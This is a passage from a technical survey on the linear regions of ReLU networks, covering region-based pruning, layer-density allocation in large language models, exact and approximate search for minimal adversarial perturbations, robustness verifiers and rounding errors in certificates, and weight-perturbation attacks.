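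Computing the bound by sampling takes 15 to 20 seconds for two layers of 100 neurons and 10 to 20 minutes for two layers of 400. A faster approximation replaces the rank with the number of nonzero rows. This takes at most a second for the smaller network, 20 seconds for the larger one and 20 minutes for AlexNet, but it overestimates the rank (63 instead of 54 in the example).

The rank estimates assume that the zeros are in random positions, but magnitude pruning zeros the smallest weights, which may be mostly in a few neurons. Someone who has the trained network could avoid this assumption by pruning a copy and computing the actual ranks.

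### What the experiments found

Cai and colleagues trained and pruned 30 networks for every combination of dataset and architecture. They tested networks with two layers of 100, 200 or 400 neurons, as well as LeNet, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the convolutional networks they pruned only the fully connected layers. As a baseline, they gave every pruned layer the same density, keeping the total number of weights the same.

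Their plots show higher accuracy with the region-based densities from the point where pruning starts to reduce accuracy down to the sparsest networks, but the gains are not tabulated. The gains are smaller when the two layers have similar numbers of weights. The first layer of an MNIST network with 400 neurons per layer has only twice as many weights as the second. In a CIFAR-10 network with 100 neurons per layer, where the gains were relatively large, the first layer has 31 times as many.

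In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues compared accuracy with actual region counts in MNIST networks with two layers of 20 neurons. They used a mixed-integer program to count the regions on lines, planes and four-dimensional slices through sample images, adding a constraint to exclude activation patterns found only on the border between regions. The number of regions, the bound and the accuracy all fell as density fell.

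### Whether regions explain the gain

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a confounding factor may affect both accuracy and the number of regions. Density is one such factor in the small-network experiment, because removing weights lowers almost any measure of capacity. They also found that the bound followed accuracy more closely than the actual region count did. This is odd if the regions themselves matter, since the bound depends only on the layer sizes and densities.

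Disconnected neurons are another possible explanation. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) found that deep, narrow networks lost the most accuracy when pruned. It attributes this to their having few neurons per layer, which makes pruning more likely to cut an entire path from input to output. Choosing densities by the region bound protects such paths, but so would the much simpler rule of giving every neuron in both layers the same number of incoming weights. In the MNIST example, this rule gives densities of about 0.56% and 4.4%, close to the improved allocation above. Comparing the two methods would show whether the region bound adds anything.

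The bound also changes little until a layer has lost about half its rank. For two layers of 100 neurons and a full-rank first layer, reducing the second layer's rank from 100 to 54 lowers the bound by only about 4%, but reducing it to 40 lowers the bound by about 95%. At moderate densities, the bound therefore gives the method little basis for choosing how much to prune from each layer. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) also state in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* that moderate pruning of individual weights has little effect on expressiveness, and they prune every layer at the same rate. Their paper shares an author with the region-bound paper.

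Cai and colleagues conjecture that an architecture with a higher maximum number of regions also tends to have more regions after ordinary training. Gaines and Bi's counts are evidence against this, because their deeper networks had only about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons. Similarly, *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that random networks with one input and very wide layers have, on average, about as many regions as hidden neurons.

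Even an accurate count of regions may be a poor guide to a network's accuracy. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) counted the regions along closed paths through shifted copies of training images. They trained unpruned ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels made wrong. The number of regions rose steadily with width, while the test error fell, rose and fell again. Test error more closely followed how far the network's output along a path departed from a simple interpolation between the affine functions at the path's ends. This measure gives little weight to neighboring regions with nearly the same affine function. Its rank correlation with the region count was between −0.15 and 0.27.

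In *SHUFFLESPARSE*, Tyagi, Young and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test for sparse networks. They study weight matrices whose nonzero entries must follow a fixed pattern, such as blocks or diagonals, which hardware can process quickly. They argue that these patterns limit rank and therefore the growth in the number of regions, and that reordering each layer's inputs restores this growth. Random reordering should then help too, but in their experiments only learned reordering did. For a vision transformer with diagonal patterns, ImageNet accuracy averaged over five sparsity levels was 76.06% without reordering, 76.05% with random reordering and 76.39% with learned reordering. Vision transformers normally use GELU, so the region theory applies to them only approximately, but the result suggests that the positions of the remaining weights matter more than the number of regions they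 could create.

### Pruning when the regions settle

*Max-Affine Spline Insights Into Deep Network Pruning* (You, Balestriero and colleagues, 2021) uses the regions to decide when to prune and which neurons to remove. A spline is a function made of simple pieces, here the affine function on each linear region. In the paper's drawings of small networks, most of the cuts could disappear without changing the decision boundary much, and the cuts moved mainly early in training.

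To detect when the cuts have settled, they record the activation pattern of every training input after each epoch. They compare patterns by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose states differ, normalized to lie between 0 and 1. They stop and prune when both distances across three consecutive epochs are below 0.15, usually after 10 to 20 of 160 epochs. This test is fairly loose, because if the distance is a share of all neuron states, nearly 15% of them can still change every epoch.

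They then look for pairs of neurons in a layer with similar cuts and remove one neuron from the most similar pair. For weights w and w′ and biases b and b′, the score is

1 − |w·w′| / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖) + ρ |b − b′|,

with ρ = 0.05 in most experiments. A low score means that the cuts are nearly parallel and the biases are close.

Removing one of two neurons with a score of 0 can change the layer's regions, although You et al. state that it does not. With one input, the pre-activations x − 1 and 2x − 1 have a score of 0, but they switch at x = 1 and x = 1/2. To fix this, divide each bias by the length of its weight vector, and reverse the signs of one neuron's weights and bias if the two weight vectors point in opposite directions. Pruning weights can also increase a layer's number of regions when cuts are parallel, contrary to another of their results. If two neurons have weights (1, 1) and different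 biases, their cuts make three regions, but setting one weight to zero makes the cuts cross, which gives four.

Pruning can also change the function even if it keeps the regions. The neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x) have the same cut but respond on opposite sides of it. In the three-neuron network, the pair h1 and h2 has a score of 1, while h3 has a score of 0.29 with either of them. The rule would therefore remove h3 or one of the other two, and without h3, class 2 can never win. Retraining after pruning can repair such damage.

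The method did well in tests that pruned each layer separately. With half of VGG-16 pruned, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 69.96%, compared with 66.10% for network slimming, a standard way to prune channels. A global version compares neurons from all layers at once, so the scores determine how much to prune from each layer. In four tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this version ranged from 0.67 percentage points worse to 0.69 points better than the best competing method, and it was worse at the highest pruning level in all four.

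The main benefit of You et al.'s method is that training takes less computation. On ImageNet, a half-pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.37% accuracy with 42% less computation than training the full network, which reached 75.99%. The most accurate competitor at this pruning level, LeGR, reached 75.3% but needed about 2.6 times as much computation as their method.

### Layer densities in large language models

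The region bound can't help choose between allocations at the densities people use for large language models, even if we ignore these models' smooth activations. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with half its entries randomly set to zero almost certainly still has full rank, and full rank remains likely until the density falls to roughly 0.2%. Every ordinary allocation would therefore get practically the same bound.

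Current rules instead estimate how sensitive each layer is. *PALS* (2026) runs sample text through the model and prunes less from layers with unusually large activations, keeping each layer's pruning rate within five percentage points of the overall target. For LLaMA-2-7B, this gave a perplexity of 11 (lower is better), compared with 24 for random allocation and 47 for allocation by gradients. Yet *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses gradients and prunes deeper layers more because their gradients are smaller. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) injects errors into individual layers and measures whether later layers amplify or reduce them. Using these measurements to correct existing importance scores improved results on several models.

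The choice of rule often matters little under light or moderate pruning. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed 20% of the weights from Qwen3-8B and found similar results whether it pruned all layers equally or used one of two sensitivity-based rules, OWL and LayerIF. At 50%, *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation* (2026) had mixed results against LayerIF, partly because its limits on each layer left little room for differences. *PALS* also helped little on newer models, possibly because their layers are more equally important.

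Larger gains have come from pruning the matrices within a layer to different densities. *Dynamic Hybrid Sparse Pruning via Fine-grained Sensitivity Allocation for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a format that keeps half the weights overall. Equal densities gave a perplexity of 8.57, AlphaPruning, which sets one density per layer, gave 8.58, and varying the density between individual matrices gave 7.90. *GroupMask* (2026) learns a separate density for every matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, it kept 36.6% of the attention weights and 56.6% of the feed-forward weights, but only about 8% of the groups of query and key weights in layers 22 to 31.

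## Finding the nearest adversarial example when the weights are known

Anyone who has a network's weights can search for the minimal adversarial perturbation, the shortest change that alters an input's label. If d_D is at most d_B, the search only has to examine the input's own linear region. Otherwise the nearest point on the decision boundary may lie in any of a vast number of surrounding regions, and the methods differ mainly in how they decide which regions to examine. An attack finds a change that alters the label, so the length of that change is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A verifier proves that no change within some radius alters the label, so that radius is a lower bound, and we know the exact distance only when the two bounds are equal.

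### DeepFool's linear step

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, assumes at each step that the affine map of the current region holds everywhere. It computes the scores and their slopes at the current point, moves straight to the nearest local decision hyperplane and checks the label there. If the label is still the original one, it repeats the step from the new point. (Implementations go slightly past the hyperplane, because a tie need not change the label.)

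At (2, −1) in the three-neuron network, where f1 − f2 equals x1, DeepFool's step leads to (0, −1), a distance of 2. The scores there are 0 and 1, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. But h3 switched on along the way, and beyond that point f1 − f2 equals 2x1 + x2, which has a different gradient direction. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −1.6), where both scores are 0.8. It is 3/√5, or about 1.342, from (2, −1), so DeepFool's step is 49% longer than necessary.

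From (2, 1), DeepFool's first step ends at (0.5, −0.5), which is still in class 1, so it takes a second step to (0, −0.5), which is in class 2. The total change has length 2.5, while the true distance is 2.236.

Croce and Hein shorten DeepFool's perturbation with a binary search along the straight line between its result and the original input. For the input (2, −1), the search gives (0.5, −1), where both scores are 0.5, and reduces the perturbation's length from 2 to 1.5. It cannot find the nearest adversarial example because that lies in a different direction from the input.

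### One region at a time

Within a single linear region, the problem is easy to solve exactly. Let Q(y) be the region containing a point y. We want the point z closest to x that satisfies three sets of linear inequalities: those that define Q(y), the limits on permitted inputs, and fl(z) ≥ fc(z), where c is the original label and l is some other class. We solve this once for each of the K − 1 other classes and keep the closest solution. A third class may score higher than l at z, but the label still differs from c. An attacker who wants a particular label has to require that its score exceed every other class's score.

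For the 2-norm, this is a convex quadratic program, because the squared distance is quadratic and the constraints are linear. For the infinity-norm, we add a variable t, require every coordinate of z − x to lie between −t and t, and minimize t, which gives a linear program. For the 1-norm, we give each coordinate its own limit and minimize the sum of the limits.

For (2, −1), the input's own region touches the boundary only at the origin, so the program returns the origin, at distance 2.236, which is worse than DeepFool's answer. In the region where h1 and h3 are active, the quadratic program returns (0.8, −1.6), the true minimum. The linear programs for that region return (1, −2), at infinity-norm distance 1, and (0.5, −1), at 1-norm distance 1.5, which are also the true minima for their norms.

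Many regions contain no piece of the boundary, so their programs have no solution. Solving the programs for every region would give the exact distance, but a network of ordinary size has far too many regions.

### Choosing regions at random

A search that finds one boundary point and then follows the boundary from region to region toward x fails in high dimensions, as Croce and Hein explain. The solution within a region usually lies where many of the region's inequalities hold with equality. If 30 neurons' cuts meet there in general position, about a billion regions surround the point, and there is no obvious one to visit next. Even if all of them could be checked, they might all give worse solutions while a better one lay farther away. In the three-neuron network, for example, the solution for the region containing (2, −1) is the origin, where all six regions meet.

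Their attack therefore picks regions by sampling points:

1. Start from DeepFool's result, shortened by the binary search, and solve the program for the region of x itself.
2. Explore. Keep ten adversarial inputs whose changes are at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. Sample ten points around each, solve the programs for their regions, and replace the worst of the ten inputs when a better one turns up. Do this five times.
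3. Search locally by sampling ten more points around the best input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with sampling radii of one half and one third of the best length so far.

This covers at most 1,531 regions. The sampling favors large regions so that a limited number of programs covers as much of the input space as possible. Croce and Hein draw the direction and the radius separately and uniformly, because points drawn uniformly from a ball would almost all be near its surface. With 784 pixels, half of them would lie in the outermost 0.1% of the radius.

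To test how close the attack comes to the smallest possible change, Croce and Hein computed the exact minimum with a mixed-integer program for the first 50 MNIST test images. They used two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons and one with hidden layers of 50 and 15. The competing attacks were DeepFool and two methods that minimize the size of the change plus a penalty for keeping the original label. One of these two is an early method based on the optimizer L-BFGS, and the other is by Carlini and Wagner. The table shows the length of each attack's change divided by the exact minimum.

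| Attack | One layer: mean | One layer: worst | Two layers: mean | Two layers: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region search | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |

The region search found the minimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about 2 seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second. The mixed-integer program, in Croce and Hein's own implementation, took over 1,000 seconds.

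That perfect score does not carry over to larger networks. Croce and Hein also tested 18 networks with one to ten layers of 1,024 neurons, too large for the exact method. On 16 of them, the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than those found by the region search. On individual images, though, the region search could do much worse, in one case finding a change almost four times as long as Carlini and Wagner's. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein took the 79 images on which the region search's change was more than 5% longer and reran the search six times, starting each run from the previous result. It then found a shorter change than Carlini and Wagner's attack on 24 of the 79. The search provides no way to check whether a change is the shortest possible, so its results are only upper bounds on the minimum, however many regions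 it visits.

### Overestimated robustness

In 2019, Croce and colleagues extended the attack from about 10,000 neurons to 2.8 million. The attack is fast mainly because it solves the dual of each quadratic program, a related maximization problem. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest change within the region, so the solver can abandon a region once this bound exceeds the best length found so far. The solver runs on a graphics card, stops after 500 iterations and is about a thousand times faster than the earlier version. Its solutions are approximate, so the program runs each one through the network to check that the label changes.

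The new search also starts from training images of other classes instead of from DeepFool's result, and it samples close to the best point so far, mostly on the side facing x. It records the activation patterns it has visited, so it never solves the same region twice.

The most striking result comes from a 2-norm attack by Croce and colleagues on an MNIST network that other researchers had trained on infinity-norm adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of 500 test images that kept their correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the training loss step by step and moves the input back whenever it leaves a ball of fixed radius. Here it used 10,000 random starts per image.

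| 2-norm radius | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 93.2 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 91.8 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 90.4 | 53.8 | 24.8 | 0.4 |

Judged by the three older attacks alone, over half the images would have seemed safe at radius 2, when almost none were. An earlier study combined the best results of 11 attacks on the same network and still found no adversarial example for 35% of images at radius 1.5. Croce and colleagues conclude that the network is only slightly less vulnerable than an ordinarily trained one. This overstates its vulnerability to small changes. At radius 1, the network kept 73.6% of its labels under the region search, compared with 47.4% for an ordinary network.

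The region search's advantage depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly better on average, and on the network with 2.8 million neurons, PGD and the region search stayed within three percentage points of each other. In the main tests, the share of images that withstood the region search was never more than 5 percentage points higher than for the best attack, while each of the other attacks was at least 50 points behind the best in some case. But the region search is slow. For 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, it took 150 hours, compared with 55 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 18 hours for each radius with PGD, and less than a minute for DeepFool.

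The largest network originally divided every image by that image's own standard deviation, which is not an affine operation. Croce and colleagues had to replace the standard deviation with a fixed constant before the geometry applied.

### Opening regions in order of distance

An exact method has to rule out every region that could contain a closer boundary point. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, do this with an algorithm called GeoCert, which works outward from x:

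1. Open the region of x. Compute the distance from x to each of its faces and to any piece of the decision boundary inside it, and put these in a queue sorted by distance.
2. Take the nearest item from the queue. If it is a piece of the boundary, stop: its distance is the answer.
3. If it is a face, open the region on the other side, unless it is already open, and add that region's faces and boundary pieces to the queue. Return to step 2.

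For (2, −1), the search goes as follows:

| Item taken | Distance | Region opened | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 0 | h1 active | edge on x1 + x2 = 0 at 0.707; edge on x2 = 0 at 1 |
| Edge on x1 + x2 = 0 | 0.707 | h1 and h3 active | boundary at 1.342 |
| Edge on x2 = 0 | 1 | h1 and h2 active | edge on x1 = 0 at 2.236 |
| Boundary | 1.342 | None, search ends | |

GeoCert opens three of the six regions. It finds the correct boundary point after opening two, but it cannot stop yet because a closer boundary point might lie beyond the edge at distance 1.

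This order guarantees the minimum. Suppose GeoCert returns a distance r but some boundary point p is closer to x. Consider the straight path from x to p, shifted slightly if it passes through a corner. If GeoCert has opened every region on the path, the boundary piece at p is already in the queue at a distance below r. Otherwise, the path enters its first unopened region through a face of an opened one, and that face is in the queue and no farther from x than p is. Either way, the queue holds an item closer than r, which GeoCert would have taken first.

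By the same argument, the search bounds the distance to the nearest adversarial example even before it ends. The distance to the nearest item in the queue is always a lower bound, which rises from 0.707 to 1 to 1.342 in the example. The distance to any boundary piece in the queue is an upper bound, and GeoCert can skip every face whose hyperplane is farther away than this bound without solving an optimization problem for it.

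The number of faces stays manageable because linear regions fit together face to face. Jordan and colleagues show that the boundary of a union of k arbitrary overlapping polytopes in n dimensions can have on the order of kⁿ⁻¹ flat parts. When the polytopes meet face to face, the boundary has at most as many flat parts as the polytopes have faces in total.

GeoCert can search fewer regions if we know how fast the score difference can change. If its slope never exceeds L, a point with margin g is at least g/L away from the boundary. GeoCert can therefore sort the faces by the smallest value on each face of the distance from x plus g/L. In the three-neuron network, the steepest slope is √5. The edge on x1 + x2 = 0 then has the value 1.342 and the edge on x2 = 0 has 1.789, so the search stops after opening two regions. Before crossing any face, the search also has a lower bound of 2/√5, or 0.894,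 on the distance to the boundary. For larger networks L is an estimate, which must not be lower than the true maximum slope.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that distinguish ones from sevens, with 40 or 70 hidden neurons, and compared it with a mixed-integer program. Both methods gave the same exact distances. In the 2-norm, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds per image on the 40-neuron network and 4.8 seconds on the 70-neuron network, while the mixed-integer program took 5.8 and 4.0 seconds. Both methods were faster on the larger network, so the number of neurons alone does not reliably predict difficulty.

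On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes. Jordan and colleagues report that GeoCert had the better lower bounds when time ran out, for example 2.25 against 2.0 and 1.62 against 1.0. But they tested the mixed-integer program only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. In all five examples, GeoCert's bound falls between the last radius the program had certified and the next one, so the coarse steps may explain the whole difference.

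### Projections instead of programs

GeoCert spends most of its time on quadratic programs that compute distances to faces. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids these programs by computing the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains a face, which takes one dot product and one division. This distance is never greater than the distance to the face, so the search misses no region within range, but it may explore regions that are too far away or activation patterns that no input produces.

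For each region that might lie within a given radius ε of x, the algorithm checks whether a local decision hyperplane is also within ε of x. If so, it runs the nearest point on that hyperplane through the network. A changed label or a tie proves that x is not robust at that radius. If the label is unchanged, the point lies outside the region, and the algorithm returns "unknown" because the boundary may still pass through the part of the region within ε.

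This happens in the three-neuron network. With ε = 1.3, x = (2, −1) is robust, since the boundary is 1.342 away. But the search still opens the region where h1 and h2 are active, because that region's edge is at distance 1. The region's local decision hyperplane, x1 + x2 = 0, is at distance 0.707, and the nearest point on it, (1.5, −1.5), is still in class 1. The search therefore returns "unknown", as it does for every ε from 1 up to 1.342. With ε = 1.4, a version that keeps searching after such a case finds (0.8, −1.6) and correctly returns "not robust". Fromherz and colleagues found that continuing the search roughly halved the number of unknown results.

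They compared the method with GeoCert and a mixed-integer program on 100 test images per network, with a 2-norm radius of 0.25 and a limit of two minutes per image. The first four networks in the table classify MNIST digits. The last two classify clothing and were trained with the region penalty described earlier.

| Hidden layers | Projections: median time | Projections: undecided | GeoCert: median time | GeoCert: timed out | Mixed-integer: timed out |
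|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 0.012 s | 5 | 11 s | 9 | 33 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.17 s | 12 | 79 s | 42 | 100 |
| 9 of 20 | 7.4 s | 40 | over 120 s | 80 | 100 |
| 3 of 40 | 6.7 s | 40 | over 120 s | 73 | 100 |
| 4 of 200, region penalty | 0.025 s | 5 | 55 s | 41 | 100 |
| 20 of 100, region penalty | 0.057 s | 7 | over 120 s | 50 | 100 |

Doubling the width of the smallest network multiplies the median time by more than 500. Because the time grows exponentially, faster arithmetic only makes slightly larger networks feasible. Training matters more, because the method easily handles a network with 2,000 neurons if few of them switch near the data, but fails on two in five images for a network with 120 ordinary neurons.

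The large advantage over mixed-integer programming holds only for the 2-norm. The verifier ERAN combines approximate bounds with a mixed-integer solver. In the infinity-norm, with a radius of 0.01, it decided every image on all six networks tested, while the projection algorithm left 5 to 12 images in 100 undecided. One reason is that a hyperplane can have several nearest points in that norm, and the algorithm may pick one that is not adversarial when another is.

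Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a breadth-first search instead. They visit the regions inside a box around x and solve the convex program in each. Whenever they find a closer adversarial input, at distance d, they shrink the box so that it extends only d from x in each direction. Once the search from (2, −1) has found (0.8, −1.6), the box excludes every input with x1 below 0.658, which rules out three of the six regions. Within the box, they go through the first layer's regions and then each one's subdivisions, checking beforehand which neurons' cuts enter the box.

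The result is exact if the search finishes, but an unfinished search provides no growing lower bound on the distance, because it visits regions in order of the number of faces crossed. The running time also varies widely. Xu and colleagues tested 50 digits on an MNIST network with layers of 40 and 20 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.05. For many images, the input's own region contained an adversarial example, but for some the search visited over 10,000 regions before finding one. The search can also check other properties along the way, such as whether the output always rises with a given input. Xu and colleagues used it to check safety rules for 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons.

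### One mixed-integer program for all regions

The mixed-integer encoding used to find stable neurons also gives exact minimal perturbations. We keep the constraints for every neuron, require some class other than c to score at least as high as c, and minimize the distance from x. Each setting of the 0-or-1 variables corresponds to one activation pattern, so the solver searches the same regions as GeoCert. But it can discard large groups of regions at once when a relaxed problem shows that none of them contains a closer adversarial example than the best one found so far. The problem stays linear for the 1-norm and infinity-norm, but the 2-norm makes the objective quadratic, which slows down every step.

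Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made this practical for larger networks. They reduced the number of 0-or-1 variables by computing the limits on each neuron only over the inputs near x. They first used interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose limits, then solved linear programs only for neurons whose state was still uncertain. They also dropped any class that provably could not have the highest score.

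In the three-neuron network, DeepFool and the binary search showed that the nearest adversarial example is at most 1.5 from (2, −1). We can therefore restrict x1 to between 0.5 and 3.5 and x2 to between −2.5 and 0.5. In this region h1 is always active, so only h2 and h3 need a variable. Of the four remaining combinations, only the one with h2 inactive and h3 active has a solution, and it gives a distance of 1.342.

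On a convolutional MNIST network trained to be robust, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image to decide whether pixel changes of up to 0.1 could alter the label. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed limits on the neurons' values over all possible images instead of only nearby ones. They were also the first to determine the exact share of MNIST test images whose label such changes can alter, which was 4.38% for one classifier. The largest networks they verified had over 100,000 ReLUs.

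That figure seems inconsistent with the result for the 60-neuron network in the table above, on which a mixed-integer program timed out for a third of the images. The norm explains part of the difference, and training probably explains much of the rest. A large share of the ReLUs in Tjeng and colleagues' networks never switched between active and inactive under the permitted changes to the input.

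A verifier that only checks whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius can also find the minimal distance by repeated halving. Starting from the range 0 to 4, nine queries narrow the distance to within 0.01. If a query times out, the minimal distance may be on either side of that radius, so the result should be given as an interval rather than a single number.

### When rounding breaks a certificate

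Like exact compression, these methods are exact only in real arithmetic, and rounding can make a certificate false. In the worked example the distance is 1.34164..., so a certificate for a radius of 1.342 would be false. A lower bound has to be rounded down, here to 1.341.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that such errors occur in real verifiers. They moved an image in steps of 0.00001 along the local slope of the score difference until the label changed, computed the length of the change, and tested whether a verifier would certify exactly that radius. A sound verifier must not certify it, because the ball of that radius around the original image contains the adversarial example they had found.

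The verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a tiny network that distinguishes zeros from ones. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16%, for an ordinary MNIST network with 100 neurons per hidden layer. Solver tolerances may account for some of these failures.

In these tests, Jin and colleagues also computed the length of the change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some changes may have been slightly longer than the certified radius. For linear classifiers, when they counted only changes that were certainly within the radius, the highest success rate on MNIST fell from 23% to 0.16%. They did not repeat this stricter test on neural networks.

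Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs. In one linear example with very large inputs, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic with controlled rounding, in which the program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up after every operation, and reports the lower limit of the radius. This method stopped all their attacks on random linear classifiers.

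### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, is a common starting point for attacks. It runs four attacks in turn, and the user doesn't have to choose a step size. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD, one repeatedly projects onto local decision hyperplanes as DeepFool does, and one uses only the network's output scores. AutoAttack tests a fixed radius, and an image that withstands all four attacks may still have an adversarial example within that radius.

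Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won that year's main competition for verifiers, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN replaces each ReLU that could be on or off with linear upper and lower bounds, carries these through the network on a graphics card, and adjusts their slopes to tighten the result. If the bounds are still too weak, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem down to single regions only in the hardest cases. NNV and nnenum are closer to region search because they can split a set of inputs exactly along the neurons' cuts. They came fifth and sixth of seven.

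The largest benchmark network had 138 million weights, but some of its test properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and the verifiers had 100 seconds to check pixel changes of 1/255. Every task was to decide whether a property holds on a given set of inputs, so the results give little information about how fast the verifiers would find minimal distances.

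Some "verified" answers also don't rest on a proof. The seventh-placed tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and may declare a property safe without a guarantee, and NNV has an optional mode with only probabilistic guarantees. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain 10 for a correct one, but the organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organizers run the claimed counterexample through the network, so a false certificate can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point errors.

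For a yes-or-no question about a large network, especially in the infinity-norm, a verifier like α,β-CROWN is now the better choice. Region search is still worth using to find exact 2-norm distances in networks with up to a few hundred neurons, or somewhat larger ones trained to have large regions. GeoCert suits cases where a partial answer is useful, because it can report a valid lower bound on the distance whenever it runs out of time. The randomized search is a useful check on gradient attacks, particularly when a ReLU network trained against one norm looks surprisingly robust in another.

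## Attacks that move the boundary, and networks with tropical layers

The attacks described so far keep the network fixed and move the input until it reaches the decision boundary. Alfarra and colleagues also consider keeping the input fixed and changing the first layer's weights until the boundary reaches the input. They use this idea and the two-zonotope theorem to build an attack, which is an ordinary attack with an extra penalty. Another group has used tropical geometry for defense by replacing a network's last layer with one that measures tropical distances.

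### Changing the weights instead of the input

The network computes f(x) = g(Ax), where A is the first weight matrix and g is everything after the first multiplication. Adding η to the input changes Ax to Ax + Aη, while adding a matrix ξ to A changes it to Ax + ξx. If Aη = ξx, g receives the same input in both cases, so the scores are the same.

Take x = (2, −1) in the three-neuron network. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −1.6), so η = (−1.2, −0.6) and Aη = (−1.2, −0.6, 1.8). The smallest matching ξ, measured by the sum of its squared entries, gives these weights:

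| Neuron | Original weights | Row of ξ | New weights | New pre-activation at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (1, 0) | (−0.48, 0.24) | (0.52, 0.24) | 0.8 |
| h2 | (0, 1) | (−0.24, 0.12) | (−0.24, 1.12) | −1.6 |
| h3 | (−1, −1) | (0.72, −0.36) | (−0.28, −1.36) | 0.8 |

Both scores are now 0.8, as they are in the original network at (0.8, −1.6). The boundary ray has rotated from the direction (1, −2) to (2, −1) and now passes through x. In the convex hull of the two zonotopes, the edge has changed from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6), which is perpendicular to x.

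The match holds only for this x. The other boundary ray also moved, from (−2, 1) to (−62, 1), and other inputs changed label. For example, (2, −2) moved from class 1 to class 2, and (−2, 0.5) from class 2 to class 1.

Most weight changes also have no matching input change. In this network the three entries of Aη always add up to zero, so no η can raise the pre-activation of h3 and leave the other two unchanged, though a change to the third row of A can. A weight change ξ therefore counts as an attack on the input exactly when some input change η satisfies Aη = ξx.

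### The optimization problem

For an input x and a target class t, Alfarra and colleagues look for η and ξ that minimize

½‖η‖² + ½ Σj (uj² + vj²) ‖ξj‖²,

where ξj is row j of ξ, and uj and vj are neuron j's weights into the two scores. The second term penalizes movement of the zonotopes' generators. (It equals half the squared movement only if no neuron has output weights of opposite signs. With uj = 1 and vj = −1, the neuron's generator in Z1 moves by 2ξj, so half its squared movement is 2‖ξj‖², but the formula gives ‖ξj‖².) The constraints are:

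- The network predicts t at x + η.
- The network with first-layer weights A + ξ predicts t at x.
- Every pixel of x + η lies between 0 and 1.
- No entry of η is larger than ε1 in size, and no entry of ξ is larger than ε2.
- Aη = ξx.

The second constraint is redundant, because it follows from the first and the last.

The method's first constraint is best implemented directly as ft ≥ fs for every other class s. The text makes clear that t should be the predicted class, but the published constraint requires the cross-entropy loss for t to be at least 1. This loss is low when the network gives t a high probability, so the constraint would push the input away from t. The published algorithm uses the same sign.

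The solver replaces Aη = ξx with a penalty, λ‖Aη − ξx‖², and raises λ from round to round. Within a round it uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each difficult part of the problem its own copy of η and gradually forces the copies to agree:

1. Update η by solving a linear system.
2. Clip a second copy so that it satisfies the limits on pixels and on η.
3. Move a third copy by a gradient step on the classification loss.
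4. Update ξ by a proximal gradient method, which alternates gradient steps with steps that enforce the bound ε2.
5. Adjust the multipliers, which grow as long as the copies disagree.

### Why this is an ordinary attack with a penalty

The matrix ξ can be removed from the problem altogether. This calculation is not in the paper. Write aj for row j of A. The condition Aη = ξx consists of one equation per neuron, ξj·x = aj·η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortest row that satisfies it is

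ξj = (aj·η) x / ‖x‖².

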